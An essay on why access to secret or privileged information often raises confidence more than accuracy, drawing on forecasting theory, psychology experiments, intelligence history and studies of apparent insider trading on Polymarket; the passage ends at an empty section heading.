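# Why access to secret information often fails to improve judgment

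## When more information should improve a judgment

Governments, investors and hospitals often rely on people who have information that others lack. Intelligence analysts read intercepted messages, and company directors see quarterly results before the market does. More recently, some auditors of AI models have been able to examine the models' weights and internal activity, while other auditors can only ask the models questions and read the answers. Research in intelligence, finance and medicine has found that such insiders sometimes judge better than outsiders, as most people expect, but often do no better and often become more confident than their accuracy warrants.

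Extra information seems harmless, because anyone who finds it useless can ignore it. Decision theorists have proved this under certain conditions, and those conditions are a good guide to where people's judgments go wrong in practice.

### Privileged, secret, and simply more

Privileged information is information that one judge has and others judging the same question lack. It doesn't have to be hidden deliberately. For example, a doctor who has watched a patient walk across the room knows something that a colleague reading the chart does not. Secret information is privileged information that somebody withholds on purpose, such as classified reports or unpublished company results. The legal phrase for such company secrets is "material, nonpublic information", which is central to the definition of illegal trading in *Spotlight on Insider Trading*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange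 Commission.

Someone can have information that others lack and still know less than they do. An analyst with one intercepted phone call may know little about the country's history, press or budget, and a well-read outsider can easily know more. Conversely, when everyone on a committee gets the same additional documents, they all know more but nobody gains an advantage over the others. The difference matters most where people compete. A trader profits from learning a fact before the rest of the market, and that profit disappears once everyone knows it, but the fact remains just as useful for estimating what the company is worth. How much information improves a forecast's accuracy depends on how far it should move the forecast and whether the forecaster moves it that far, regardless of who else has it.

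Insiders and outsiders usually differ in training, incentives and time spent on the question as well as in access to secrets, so a gap between their judgments, or the lack of one, may have little to do with the secrets. A cleaner test would be to give extra information to the same judges, or to randomly chosen ones, and see what changes.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for probability forecasts goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Somebody who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's formula also counted the gap for the non-event, so his scores on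 yes-or-no questions are twice as large. The figures here use the scale from 0 to 1.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the squared gap meets this requirement. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 43% expects the best score from saying 43%. Brier wrote that one who forecasts only 0% or 100% without the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself".

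A forecaster's score means little without a benchmark. The natural one is the base rate, which is how often an event of this kind happens. In Brier's illustration, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21. The ten actual forecasts did better, at 0.095, so the forecaster knew something beyond the base rate.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time; when it was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain became more common as the stated chance rose. But those at the top of the scale were overconfident, meaning they expressed more certainty than their accuracy warranted. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who gives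 the base rate every day may be perfectly calibrated without providing any information specific to tomorrow.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and many other facts. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both probabilities are correct, so a bettor can't choose between them by asking which is correct.

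In a 1967 note, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing among several acts never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it if the observation might change which act is best. His proof assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and then pick the act with the highest expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Christian Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

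The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the result with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it is better not to bet and get zero. But suppose a free, accurate weather report is available, and horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, while horse B has the same chance in sunshine. A bettor who reads the report first backs the favoured horse and expects to gain 25 cents.

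The proof itself is one line. Write $E_k$ for the possible results of the observation, $A_j$ for the available acts and $EU$ for expected payoff:

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The chooser on the left picks the best act separately for each result, while the chooser on the right must pick one act for all of them. Choosing separately cannot do worse, because an informed chooser can always ignore the evidence and pick the same act every time.

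David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source is at least as useful as another to every ideal reasoner in every decision exactly when the other is a garbled version of it. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Under the Brier score, the "act" is the number the forecaster states. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has a matching scoring rule, and derives from this that more information always helps.

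Good's guarantee concerns averages, so true information can still mislead in a particular case. Those averages use the judge's own probabilities, so somebody with badly mistaken beliefs about a source will expect to gain from it just as an expert does.

### What real judges lack

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms set out the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not change the world or the available acts. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates this condition, because the match is then used up. The judge must also be certain that they will update correctly and act on the result.

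People with secret information fail to meet these conditions in ordinary ways. For example, they seldom know how reliable the source is. An informant recruited last month, unlike a weather station, has no track record. An ideal reasoner would average over the possible levels of reliability, weighting each by its probability, but if those probabilities are wrong, the forecast can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

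People also combine evidence badly, for instance by neglecting base rates. Neth shows that the prospect of doing so can make it better to decline free evidence. Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and may see the first toss for free. If it lands heads, the correct probability of another head is two in three, so an even $1 bet on heads is worth 33 cents on average. If she overreacts and puts the probability at 90%, a bet on heads that wins $2 or loses $10 looks just as good to her, but it loses $2 on average. If the chance that she will overreact and take that bet is more than one in seven, she does better not to look at the first toss.

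A foreign service may plant a document for analysts to find. Ideal reasoners who knew how often this happens could allow for it, but an adversary has good reason to hide this from them and can change its behaviour as they change theirs. Neth points out that a manipulator can even use true statements, selected for their effect. The problem is not limited to gullible reasoners. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) restates a known limit on Good's result: additional information can lower the expected payoff in strategic settings, where what one does alters how likely the various states of the world are. Wolfgang Schwarz gives a toy case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would choose without any evidence, and puts a dollar in that one. Somebody then offers the person a note, 90% likely to be right, that names the box with the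 dollar. The person can expect 90 cents after reading the note, compared with a dollar if they leave it unread.

Reading secret files also takes time away from the public record, and having more to process may change how people weigh evidence. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people with limited attention and processing capacity, and predicts that they overreact when the environment is complex.

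The option of ignoring evidence helps protect people from being made worse off by it, but not everyone has that option. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious agent who works with a range of probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case. Free information can have negative value for this agent if the agent must act on the signal, but not if the agent can disregard it. An official who would lose their job for doing nothing after a warning of an attack arguably has to act on the warning.

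### One report, read well and badly

Suppose that 20% of countries in a certain condition have a coup within a year, and that a secret report of a plot in one of them has just arrived. How much the report should change the forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a report is if a coup will happen than if it won't. If reports like this one arrive in 60% of the cases where a coup follows and in 20% of the cases where none does, the ratio is 3. Out of 100 such countries, 20 have coups, and reports precede 12 of them. Reports also arrive in 16 of the 80 countries that don't have coups. A coup therefore follows 12 of the 28 reports, so the forecast should rise from 20% to 43%.

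If the true chance is $p$ and the judge says $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is uncertainty that this evidence cannot remove. The second is the penalty for missing the right figure, which is the same whether the estimate is too high or too low. The table gives expected scores after the report arrives.

| How the judge treats the report | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
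|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (ratio of 1) | 20% | 0.297 |
| Underweights it (ratio of 2) | 33% | 0.254 |
| Weights it correctly (ratio of 3) | 43% | 0.245 |
| Overweights it (ratio of 6) | 60% | 0.274 |
| Overweights it to break-even (ratio of about 7.7) | 66% | 0.297 |
| Treats it as near-proof (ratio of 20) | 83% | 0.409 |

Ignoring the report leaves the forecast 23 points too low. Treating the ratio as about 7.7 produces a forecast of 66%, which is 23 points too high and therefore equally bad. A judge who reads more into the report than that would have done better not to open it, even though it is genuine and points in the right direction.

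Interpreting the reports correctly improves the score only modestly. Over all 100 countries, a judge who does so, and who also lowers the chance to 11% when there is no report, averages 0.140. Someone with no access who always says 20% averages 0.160. A judge who responds correctly when there is no report but treats every report as near-proof averages 0.186.

The economist Mark Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that people who move only part of the way from their prior belief to the right answer never do worse, on average, than they would with no information, though they may waste some of it. For people who move too far, there is always some decision in which information leaves them worse off. Their loss has no upper limit, as with the harm from a needless war, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1.

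Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying how far the decks differed. Participants made too little of strong signals and too much of weak ones, and treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. A ratio of 3 is strong by this measure, so people who know the ratio would probably underuse the report, but somebody holding a secret document usually does not know the ratio. When the evidence is very weak, doubling its strength leaves the reader no more accurate than someone who never saw it, because the forecast overshoots the right figure by about as much as the base rate fell short of it.

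### Three kinds of failure

Accuracy may not rise because the judge gives the information too little weight, like the one who stays at 20%, or too much, like the one who moves to 66%. It also doesn't rise when the information is worthless and the judge rightly ignores it.

Accuracy may fall, as it does at 83%.

A judge can be overconfident even when the information has helped. The judge who says 60% does better than the one who ignored the report, yet coups follow only 43% of such reports. The gap is much larger for the judge who says 83%, who expects a Brier score of about 0.14 and gets 0.41. Whitmeyer makes a related point about people who distort evidence in a consistent way. Some of them can always calculate that more information is valuable, even though a correct calculation shows that it sometimes leaves them worse off.

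Studies often measure one of these outcomes and leave readers to assume another. In a much-cited experiment, horse-race handicappers given more information grew more confident but no more accurate. When this happens to experts, their forecasts are harder to rely on, though no worse, because listeners can no longer tell from the experts' confidence when they are right.

Researchers disagree about which failure is typical, and why. Sceptics hold that people making a judgment soon have most of the information they can use, so more mainly adds confidence. Others argue that a few secrets are decisive, with likelihood ratios so high that no amount of public reading can replace them. A third group thinks access matters less than how people weigh, combine and check what they receive, including whether they trust a report more merely because it is secret.

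## The case that extra information mostly adds confidence

The sceptical view is best known from Richards Heuer, who wrote a series of articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The agency later published them as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Heuer concluded from experiments on doctors, stock market analysts and other experts that once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgment, more information generally makes them more confident but no more accurate. He also concluded that they use much less of the information than they think they do. He questioned the belief, which shapes intelligence budgets, that analysts go wrong mainly because they lack information.

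Heuer acknowledged that, despite these findings, further information sometimes improves an analysis, and contradictory information can make an analyst less sure. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analytical branch, recommended Heuer's chapter on the subject in a foreword, but added that more than 30 years in the business had biased him towards the view that "there is no such thing as too much information or expertise".

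### Horses, patients and football

The experiment that Heuer described most fully comes from *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk that the psychologist Paul Slovic gave to investment researchers in 1973. Slovic wanted to know why people depart from rules they mean to follow, and he used horse racing to study information overload. He showed eight expert handicappers a list of 88 facts from a typical past-performance chart, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. Each chose the five facts he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Slovic supplied those facts for 40 past races, disguised so that nobody could recognise the horses. The experts ranked the top five horses in each race four times, with more of their chosen facts each time, and stated their confidence.

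*Additional information*, a chapter of online notes on decision making, gives the handicappers' average results. With five facts, they picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so they were doing better than chance and knew roughly how much better. With 10 facts and with 40, they still picked the winner 17% of the time, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%.

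Average accuracy stayed flat, but three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. These differences may be luck, because 17% of 40 races is only about seven winners, and one or two races could move somebody from one group to another. All eight grew more confident, but they also grew less consistent. The blogger Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, reprints a passage in which Slovic compared two rankings of the same race by the same expert. The expert was more likely to pick a different winner the second time when he had more information.

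Because the handicappers chose their favourite facts first, the study tested the value of additional facts they considered less useful. It doesn't show that the first five facts were useless, or that a better fact than any of those five would have made no difference.

Stuart Oskamp had found the same pattern among psychologists in 1965. He divided one man's case history into four chronological parts and gave them in turn to 32 psychologists with varying experience. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. According to Heuer's account in the CIA chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy hardly improved. However, they all judged the same patient, who was described as relatively normal, and the result might have been different for a case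 with one revealing episode in the last part.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie's *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008) reports three studies, at least one of them with people who knew college football well. The psychologist Art Markman describes the design of the football study in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). The researchers withheld the teams' names and gave participants six measures of each team's performance, such as average yards gained. Participants predicted the winner and the points margin, then predicted again after each further set of six measures, until they had seen 30. The share of winners they picked rose from 63% to 67%, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

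Markman treats the accuracy as unchanged, but a four-point difference is not negligible. Tsai and her coauthors claimed only that confidence increases more than accuracy does, so people who cite the study as proof that extra information is useless are overstating its findings.

In these experiments the average judge did no worse with more information, but in a basketball study extra information reduced accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) ran four experiments in which people predicted National Basketball Association games from one season. Everyone saw each team's win record and the halftime score, and half of the participants also learned which teams were playing. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and they believed it improved their predictions, but it lowered participants' accuracy. Those who knew the names relied less on the statistics,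 partly because they tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names won less.

The names were correct, and a well-informed fan could have used them to recall an injury or a change of coach. The fans could also have ignored the names, but they saw no reason to.

### Why accuracy stalls while confidence rises

People base most judgments on a few facts, even when they believe they are weighing many. In one experiment, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield and the ratio of price to earnings, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. Researchers fitted a statistical model to each analyst's predictions, and the model described the analyst's method better than the analyst did. The CIA chapter reports at least eight studies of this kind, all of which found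 that experts overestimated the influence of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on one or two major ones. The psychologist Roger Shepard guessed that people remember having attended to each factor at some point, but fail to notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

People also settle on an answer early. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants, who typically received evidence piece by piece and stopped when they had decided. They needed less evidence than people expect to need. Evidence that arrives after someone has decided has to change an existing opinion, which is harder than forming one.

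Even somebody who used every fact would gain less than the number of facts suggests, because facts overlap. A football team that gains many yards usually scores many points too, so the second figure adds little to the first. Suppose that each of $n$ clues gives an estimate whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two clues have correlation $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

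$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the correlation between the clues is 0.5, going from 5 clues to 40 reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by about 8%. Someone who assumes the clues are independent would expect a 65% reduction. Something similar happened at the racetrack, where the experts' accuracy barely changed but they thought they were improving.

Overlap does more damage when people count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a secret report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised the chance of a coup from 20% to 43%. Suppose a second report merely repeats the first informant's story. The right forecast is still 43%. An analyst who thinks the reports are independent multiplies the two ratios to get 9 and forecasts 69%. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.314, worse than the 0.297 of someone who read neither report.

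Some facts look relevant but fit every explanation equally well, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Heuer gives the example of warning signs of an attack, many of which, such as troop movements, would also appear if a government were bluffing to apply diplomatic pressure. An analyst who looks only for signs of an attack can collect a long list of them and learn very little about whether one is coming.

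An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how easily extra information can add confidence without correcting a mistake. He gave 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. They could propose other sequences and hear whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" might propose 8, 10, 14 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was any three ascending numbers, and only a sequence that broke the suspected rule, such as 1, 3, 5, could have revealed the mistake. Only six people were right the first time they thought they had the answer.

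Useless facts can also make judgment worse by leading people to give less weight to useful ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found something similar in 19 experiments with 10,895 people who predicted sports results. When people thought about other details of a game before picking the winner, they gave less weight to the information that best predicted the winner. Kelly's explanation is that people used those details in their forecasts because they were fresh in memory. Participants did not need new facts for this to happen.

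Dilution explains why accuracy might fall, but not why confidence rises. If useless facts weaken the influence of useful ones, people should become less sure. Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, found this drop in confidence in a simple visual task. Participants judged whether a flickering grid contained more blue or orange pixels, and the researchers added white pixels, which had no bearing on the answer. As the share of white pixels rose from none to half, accuracy and confidence both fell.

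So something else must be raising confidence in the sports and clinical studies, most likely the amount of information. Heuer thought that analysts grow more confident because so much data seems to support their conclusions. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use the information they receive. Markman adds that having more facts leaves people freer to pick the ones that fit their story. These explanations would not apply to the white pixels, because nobody could mistake them for evidence, while football statistics look as though they should help.

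### When more information did help

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, got the opposite result from Slovic and Oskamp. They asked some participants for best estimates of a set of quantities and others for ranges, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below the range and a 5% chance that it lay above. As in earlier studies, the ranges were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. But people with more information gave wider ranges and predicted more accurately, so they were less overconfident. Those with less information gave more extreme estimates and were more certain of them.

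The type of question may explain the difference. A handicapper who must name a winner can treat each new fact as support for the choice already made. Someone who must give a range has to consider how far off the estimate could be, and conflicting facts are a reminder that the error could be large. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the two types of question.

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, first asked 183 people to judge which of several types of object was most common on a screen. The objects appeared for four seconds at a time, and participants could view them as often as they liked before answering. People who looked more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.42) and somewhat better calibrated. However, careful people may both look more often and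 judge better, so this doesn't prove that the extra looks helped.

Their second study dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 220 people to see two, five or eight views. Accuracy rose from 61% with two views to about 72% with five, then stopped rising. Confidence kept rising, from 56% to 64% to 70%. The change from five views to eight looks like the racetrack result, because confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. But these participants had been underconfident, and the added confidence brought them to an almost exact match with their accuracy at eight views.

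The formula for expected Brier scores can put the three studies on one scale. The figures in the last column below are rough because they assume every judgment had the average chance of being right and the average confidence.

| Study | Information | Correct | Average confidence | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic, horse races | 5 facts | 17% | 19% | 0.142 |
| Slovic, horse races | 40 facts | 17% | over 30% | over 0.158 |
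| Tsai and colleagues, football | 6 measures | 63% | 68% | 0.236 |
| Tsai and colleagues, football | 30 measures | 67% | 79% | 0.236 |
| Haran and colleagues, objects | 2 views | 61% | 56% | 0.241 |
| Haran and colleagues, objects | 5 views | 72% | 64% | 0.209 |
| Haran and colleagues, objects | 8 views | 71% | 70% | 0.206 |

The handicappers' score got worse even though they picked as many winners as before. With 40 facts, they would have scored better, at 0.146, by giving each of their picks a 10% chance of winning. The football experts' score did not change, because their growing overconfidence cancelled what they gained by picking more winners. Had they kept their original confidence of 68%, they would have scored about 0.221, so the extra measures did contain useful information. In the object task, extra information helped.

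In a third study by Haran and colleagues, 200 participants tried to pick the winners of ten real American football games, and could request up to ten facts about the teams before each choice. In the six games that the team with the better record won, people who had requested more facts did better. In the four upsets they did worse, and the relationship was stronger. The facts favoured the team with the better record, and people who had gathered more of them tended to pick that team. Four upsets in ten games is a normal rate in this league, but a study of upsets alone would make information look harmful.

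Recent work gives the older findings only partial support. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, modelled an experiment on Oskamp's, with 86 undergraduates who diagnosed illnesses as symptoms appeared in three stages. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 15 points to 19 and then 21, as Oskamp's result would predict, but the increase was not statistically significant. The students' prior knowledge mattered more. One group had no reference material, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third kept the sheet throughout. The five-minute group was by far the most overconfident, with a gap of 37 points by the last stage, compared with 3 for those who kept the sheet.

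Hong and colleagues then let the students choose whether to see more symptoms. After the first symptom, the five-minute group asked for more in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups, so a little information had made them less willing to get more. But the students with the most information at hand were the least overconfident, which does not follow from the sceptical view.

Training may matter more than the amount of information. In *The more the better?*, Dickert asked 90 people to judge whether the perpetrators in eight real German criminal cases had acted with premeditation. Those with legal training agreed with the Federal Court of Justice more often, and their advantage did not depend on how much information they had about the case.

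### From the racetrack to secret files

All these experiments varied how much information people had, or what kind, but not whether it was secret. The facts were true, nobody had planted them, and no one had to wonder whether an informant was lying. The experiments therefore don't show whether analysts with clearances forecast better than outsiders, or whether people give a report too much weight because it is marked secret. The results apply to classified work only to the extent that getting secret files is like getting more racing statistics.

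In the CIA chapter, Heuer argued that most of the information an analyst receives is either more detail about factors the analyst is already considering or information about factors that have no real influence on the judgment. Neither kind improves accuracy much, because accuracy depends on having the right values for the few factors that matter and a sound idea of how those factors produce the outcome, which Heuer called a mental model.

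How much new information can help depends on the question. To judge whether a military division is ready for combat, analysts follow fairly well-established rules, and their answer is about as good as their data. Political forecasting has no such agreed rules. Analysts interpret an unexpected event through assumptions they may not know they hold, and two of them can read the same cable and disagree. More cables won't correct a faulty assumption if analysts interpret each one through it. Experience often won't correct it either, because analysts get little systematic feedback, and when a forecast comes true they seldom know whether their reasons were right.

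For this reason Heuer disliked the common comparison of intelligence to a mosaic, in which the picture appears once enough pieces are in place. He thought analysts usually form the picture first and then choose pieces to fit. He preferred to compare the analyst to a doctor, who thinks of several illnesses that could explain the symptoms and orders the test that will distinguish between them. Some evidence from medicine supports him. In a series of experiments on diagnosis, medical students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly were less accurate than average.

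However, an analyst still needs evidence that answers a specific question, as a doctor needs a test result. If the analyst has narrowed the question to whether a general has received orders to attack, an intercepted copy of the orders is more useful than any amount of reading about the general's career. Nothing in Heuer's argument suggests otherwise.

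## The case that some secrets are decisive

On the opposing view, some questions depend on a single hidden fact, and no amount of skill with public information makes up for not having it. For example, once a general has decided what to do and issued orders, anyone who intercepts them can read the decision. The handicappers and psychologists in the sceptics' experiments received only more clues, such as a fortieth fact about a racehorse.

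Likelihood ratios support this view. Suppose the report in the earlier coup example had been a copy of the plotters' orders, with a ratio of 100 instead of 3. The right forecast would then be 96% instead of 43%, with an expected Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.62 for someone who stayed at 20%. Misjudging the ratio barely changes the expected score. A reader who takes it to be 50 would forecast 93% and one who takes it to be 1,000 would forecast 99.6%, but both would still score about 0.04. The danger is that the document only looks this strong, for example because it is forged.

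### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officials distinguish between secrets and mysteries. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, gave the best-known account in a 1994 article in *Foreign Affairs*. A secret is a concrete fact that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, such as how many missiles a country has. A mystery is a question that nobody can yet answer. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later. Yeltsin himself didn't know, so no spy could steal the answer from him. Gregory Treverton, Nye's deputy at the council, made the same distinction but called secrets "puzzles". Robert Gates, who directed the CIA in the early 1990s, also spoke of secrets and mysteries, and it is hard to say who did so first.

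Secrets in Nye's sense are a small part of what governments classify. A file full of stolen documents can still concern a mystery, such as whether a regime will survive the decade. A mystery can also become a secret. Whether a president will order an air strike is a mystery until the president decides, and a secret from then until the bombs fall. Even after the decision, bad weather or a change of mind can stop the strike, so the people planning it shouldn't be certain it will happen.

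The company Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people who were consistently the most accurate in a tournament that US intelligence sponsored. Its head, Warren Hatch, conceded in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that their forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, as when leaders base political decisions on classified data.

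### The warning about Ukraine

The American warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the usual modern example. From November 2021, US officials told allies that Russia was preparing a large attack. Commercial satellite pictures showed troops near the border, but Russia would also have gathered troops for a bluff, an ambiguity Heuer had noted in warning signs generally. American agencies reportedly also had intelligence on Russia's war plans, which was harder to explain as part of a bluff. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later.

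Many outside experts had expected a bluff, because an invasion seemed likely to do Russia more harm than good. People on public forecasting sites generally treated an invasion as a serious possibility, but were much less sure than the White House. French intelligence was sceptical too. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, later told *Le Monde* that the services had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options.

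The comparison between people with and without secret information is imperfect here, because the US government published much of what it knew and public forecasters were partly responding to American intelligence. Some analysts who relied on public evidence, including Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, also warned of a major war. Allies who had received American briefings still doubted the conclusion.

The same agencies misjudged how well Ukraine would resist. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that doubting the Ukrainians' will to fight had been a bad assessment. Russia's decision to invade was a secret its planners already knew, but even their complete war plans would not have resolved the mystery of how hard Ukrainians would fight.

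### Betting on air strikes

Governments rarely publish their secret forecasts, but some people appear to have used secret information to bet on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 17 cents therefore implies a 17% chance. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in total by betting on a strike on Iran by 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. A forecaster who agreed with the market would have had a Brier score of 0.69 on that question, and one who said 95% would have scored 0.0025.

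Timing is often the valuable part of a secret. The public may know that an attack is likely without knowing the day. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen. Contracts that named a specific day cost 10 cents on average, while those covering more than a week cost 43 cents. Someone who knew the day could therefore make much more money from a single-day contract. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date.

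The Collective, a research group that studies corruption, also looked for a wider pattern in all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It counted every case in which one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these "longshot" bets should win. Across the whole site 14% won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets.

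The Collective picked bets by their size and price, which are set before anyone knows the outcome, so its selection does not explain this high win rate. Longshots also won more often when an institution such as an army or a central bank determined the outcome (28%) than when it depended on what an individual politician said or did (15%). This difference fits insider trading, because many people help to plan a military operation, while few know in advance which words a president will use.

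However, the 52% is weaker evidence than it looks, because many bets can depend on one event. Before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, bettors placed 19 longshot bets in the markets for three different days, and the strike settled all three. A few such surprises could produce hundreds of winning bets. The prices may also have been too low for reasons unrelated to secrets. If most traders underestimated how willing governments had become to use force, a well-read outsider could have won by betting against them. The Collective notes that many longshots won in 2024 because the markets had underrated Donald Trump's chances in the presidential election.

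The Collective found that more longshots won than lost in five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed. A further problem with this finding is that the Collective counted back from the actual closing time. A market on whether a strike will happen by a certain date closes early only if the strike happens, so every late bet on a strike in a market that closed early was bound to win.

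### Screens that select winners

Mitts and Ofir, law professors at Columbia and the University of Haifa, searched for informed trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets over two years. Their best-known result is that suspicious traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in abnormal profit. They scored each trader in each market on five signals: how large the bet was compared with other people's, how large it was compared with the trader's other bets, how soon before the event it was placed, how one-sided the trading was, and how profitable it was.

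The last signal, profitability, makes the win rate partly circular, since a screen that favours profitable trades will find traders who won. Maksym Nechepurenko, a researcher at a technology company, points out in *ForesightFlow* (2026) that the screen therefore depends on something nobody can observe until afterwards. Mitts and Ofir report a win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but that rules out luck only if the simulated traders went through the same selection for profit.

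Mitts also uses "informed" broadly. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he applies the term to traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election, because no one else had their results. Those traders had privileged information, but they produced it by analysing the question better, which is what the sceptics recommend.

Two other projects have the same difficulty to different degrees. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose work Nechepurenko (2026) reviews in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They tested for skill by replaying each account's trades 10,000 times with the direction of its bets chosen at random, and separately flagged accounts that behaved like one-time insiders. The Collective's follow-up, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders,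 threatening operational security*, looks at "Orcas", specialised accounts that win most of their longshots.

| Screen | How it selects | Result | Circular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective, longshots | Size and price of bet | 52% won in military markets | No |
| Mitts and Ofir | Size, timing, one-sidedness and profit | 69.9% won | Partly |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues, skilled accounts | Beating random versions of their own trades | 44% still counted as skilled on other events | No, because the second test used new events |
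| Gómez-Cram and colleagues, suspected insiders | New account, one event, later inactivity, volume and profit | 1,950 accounts flagged | Partly |
| Collective, Orcas | Winning at least 75% of longshots in one or two types of market | Average return of 132% | Yes |

The Orcas' returns prove little, but more than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, which was not part of how the group was defined. The follow-up also found that professional traders and bots copy the Orcas' bets. This makes the 52% harder to interpret, because one insider's bet may lead to several winning bets by people who know only that someone seems confident.

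Large profits alone are poor evidence of knowledge. The Jerusalem Post reports that, in the study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, only 12% of the biggest winners did better than the random replays, and about 60% of the lucky ones lost money on other events. The skill test can't show whether insiders are behind the rest, because it covers only accounts that bet on ten or more events and would miss a soldier who bets on one operation. crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* adds that each dollar from suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as a dollar from skilled traders. But the suspected insiders concentrated on too few events to explain why the market as a whole is accurate.

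### The prosecutions

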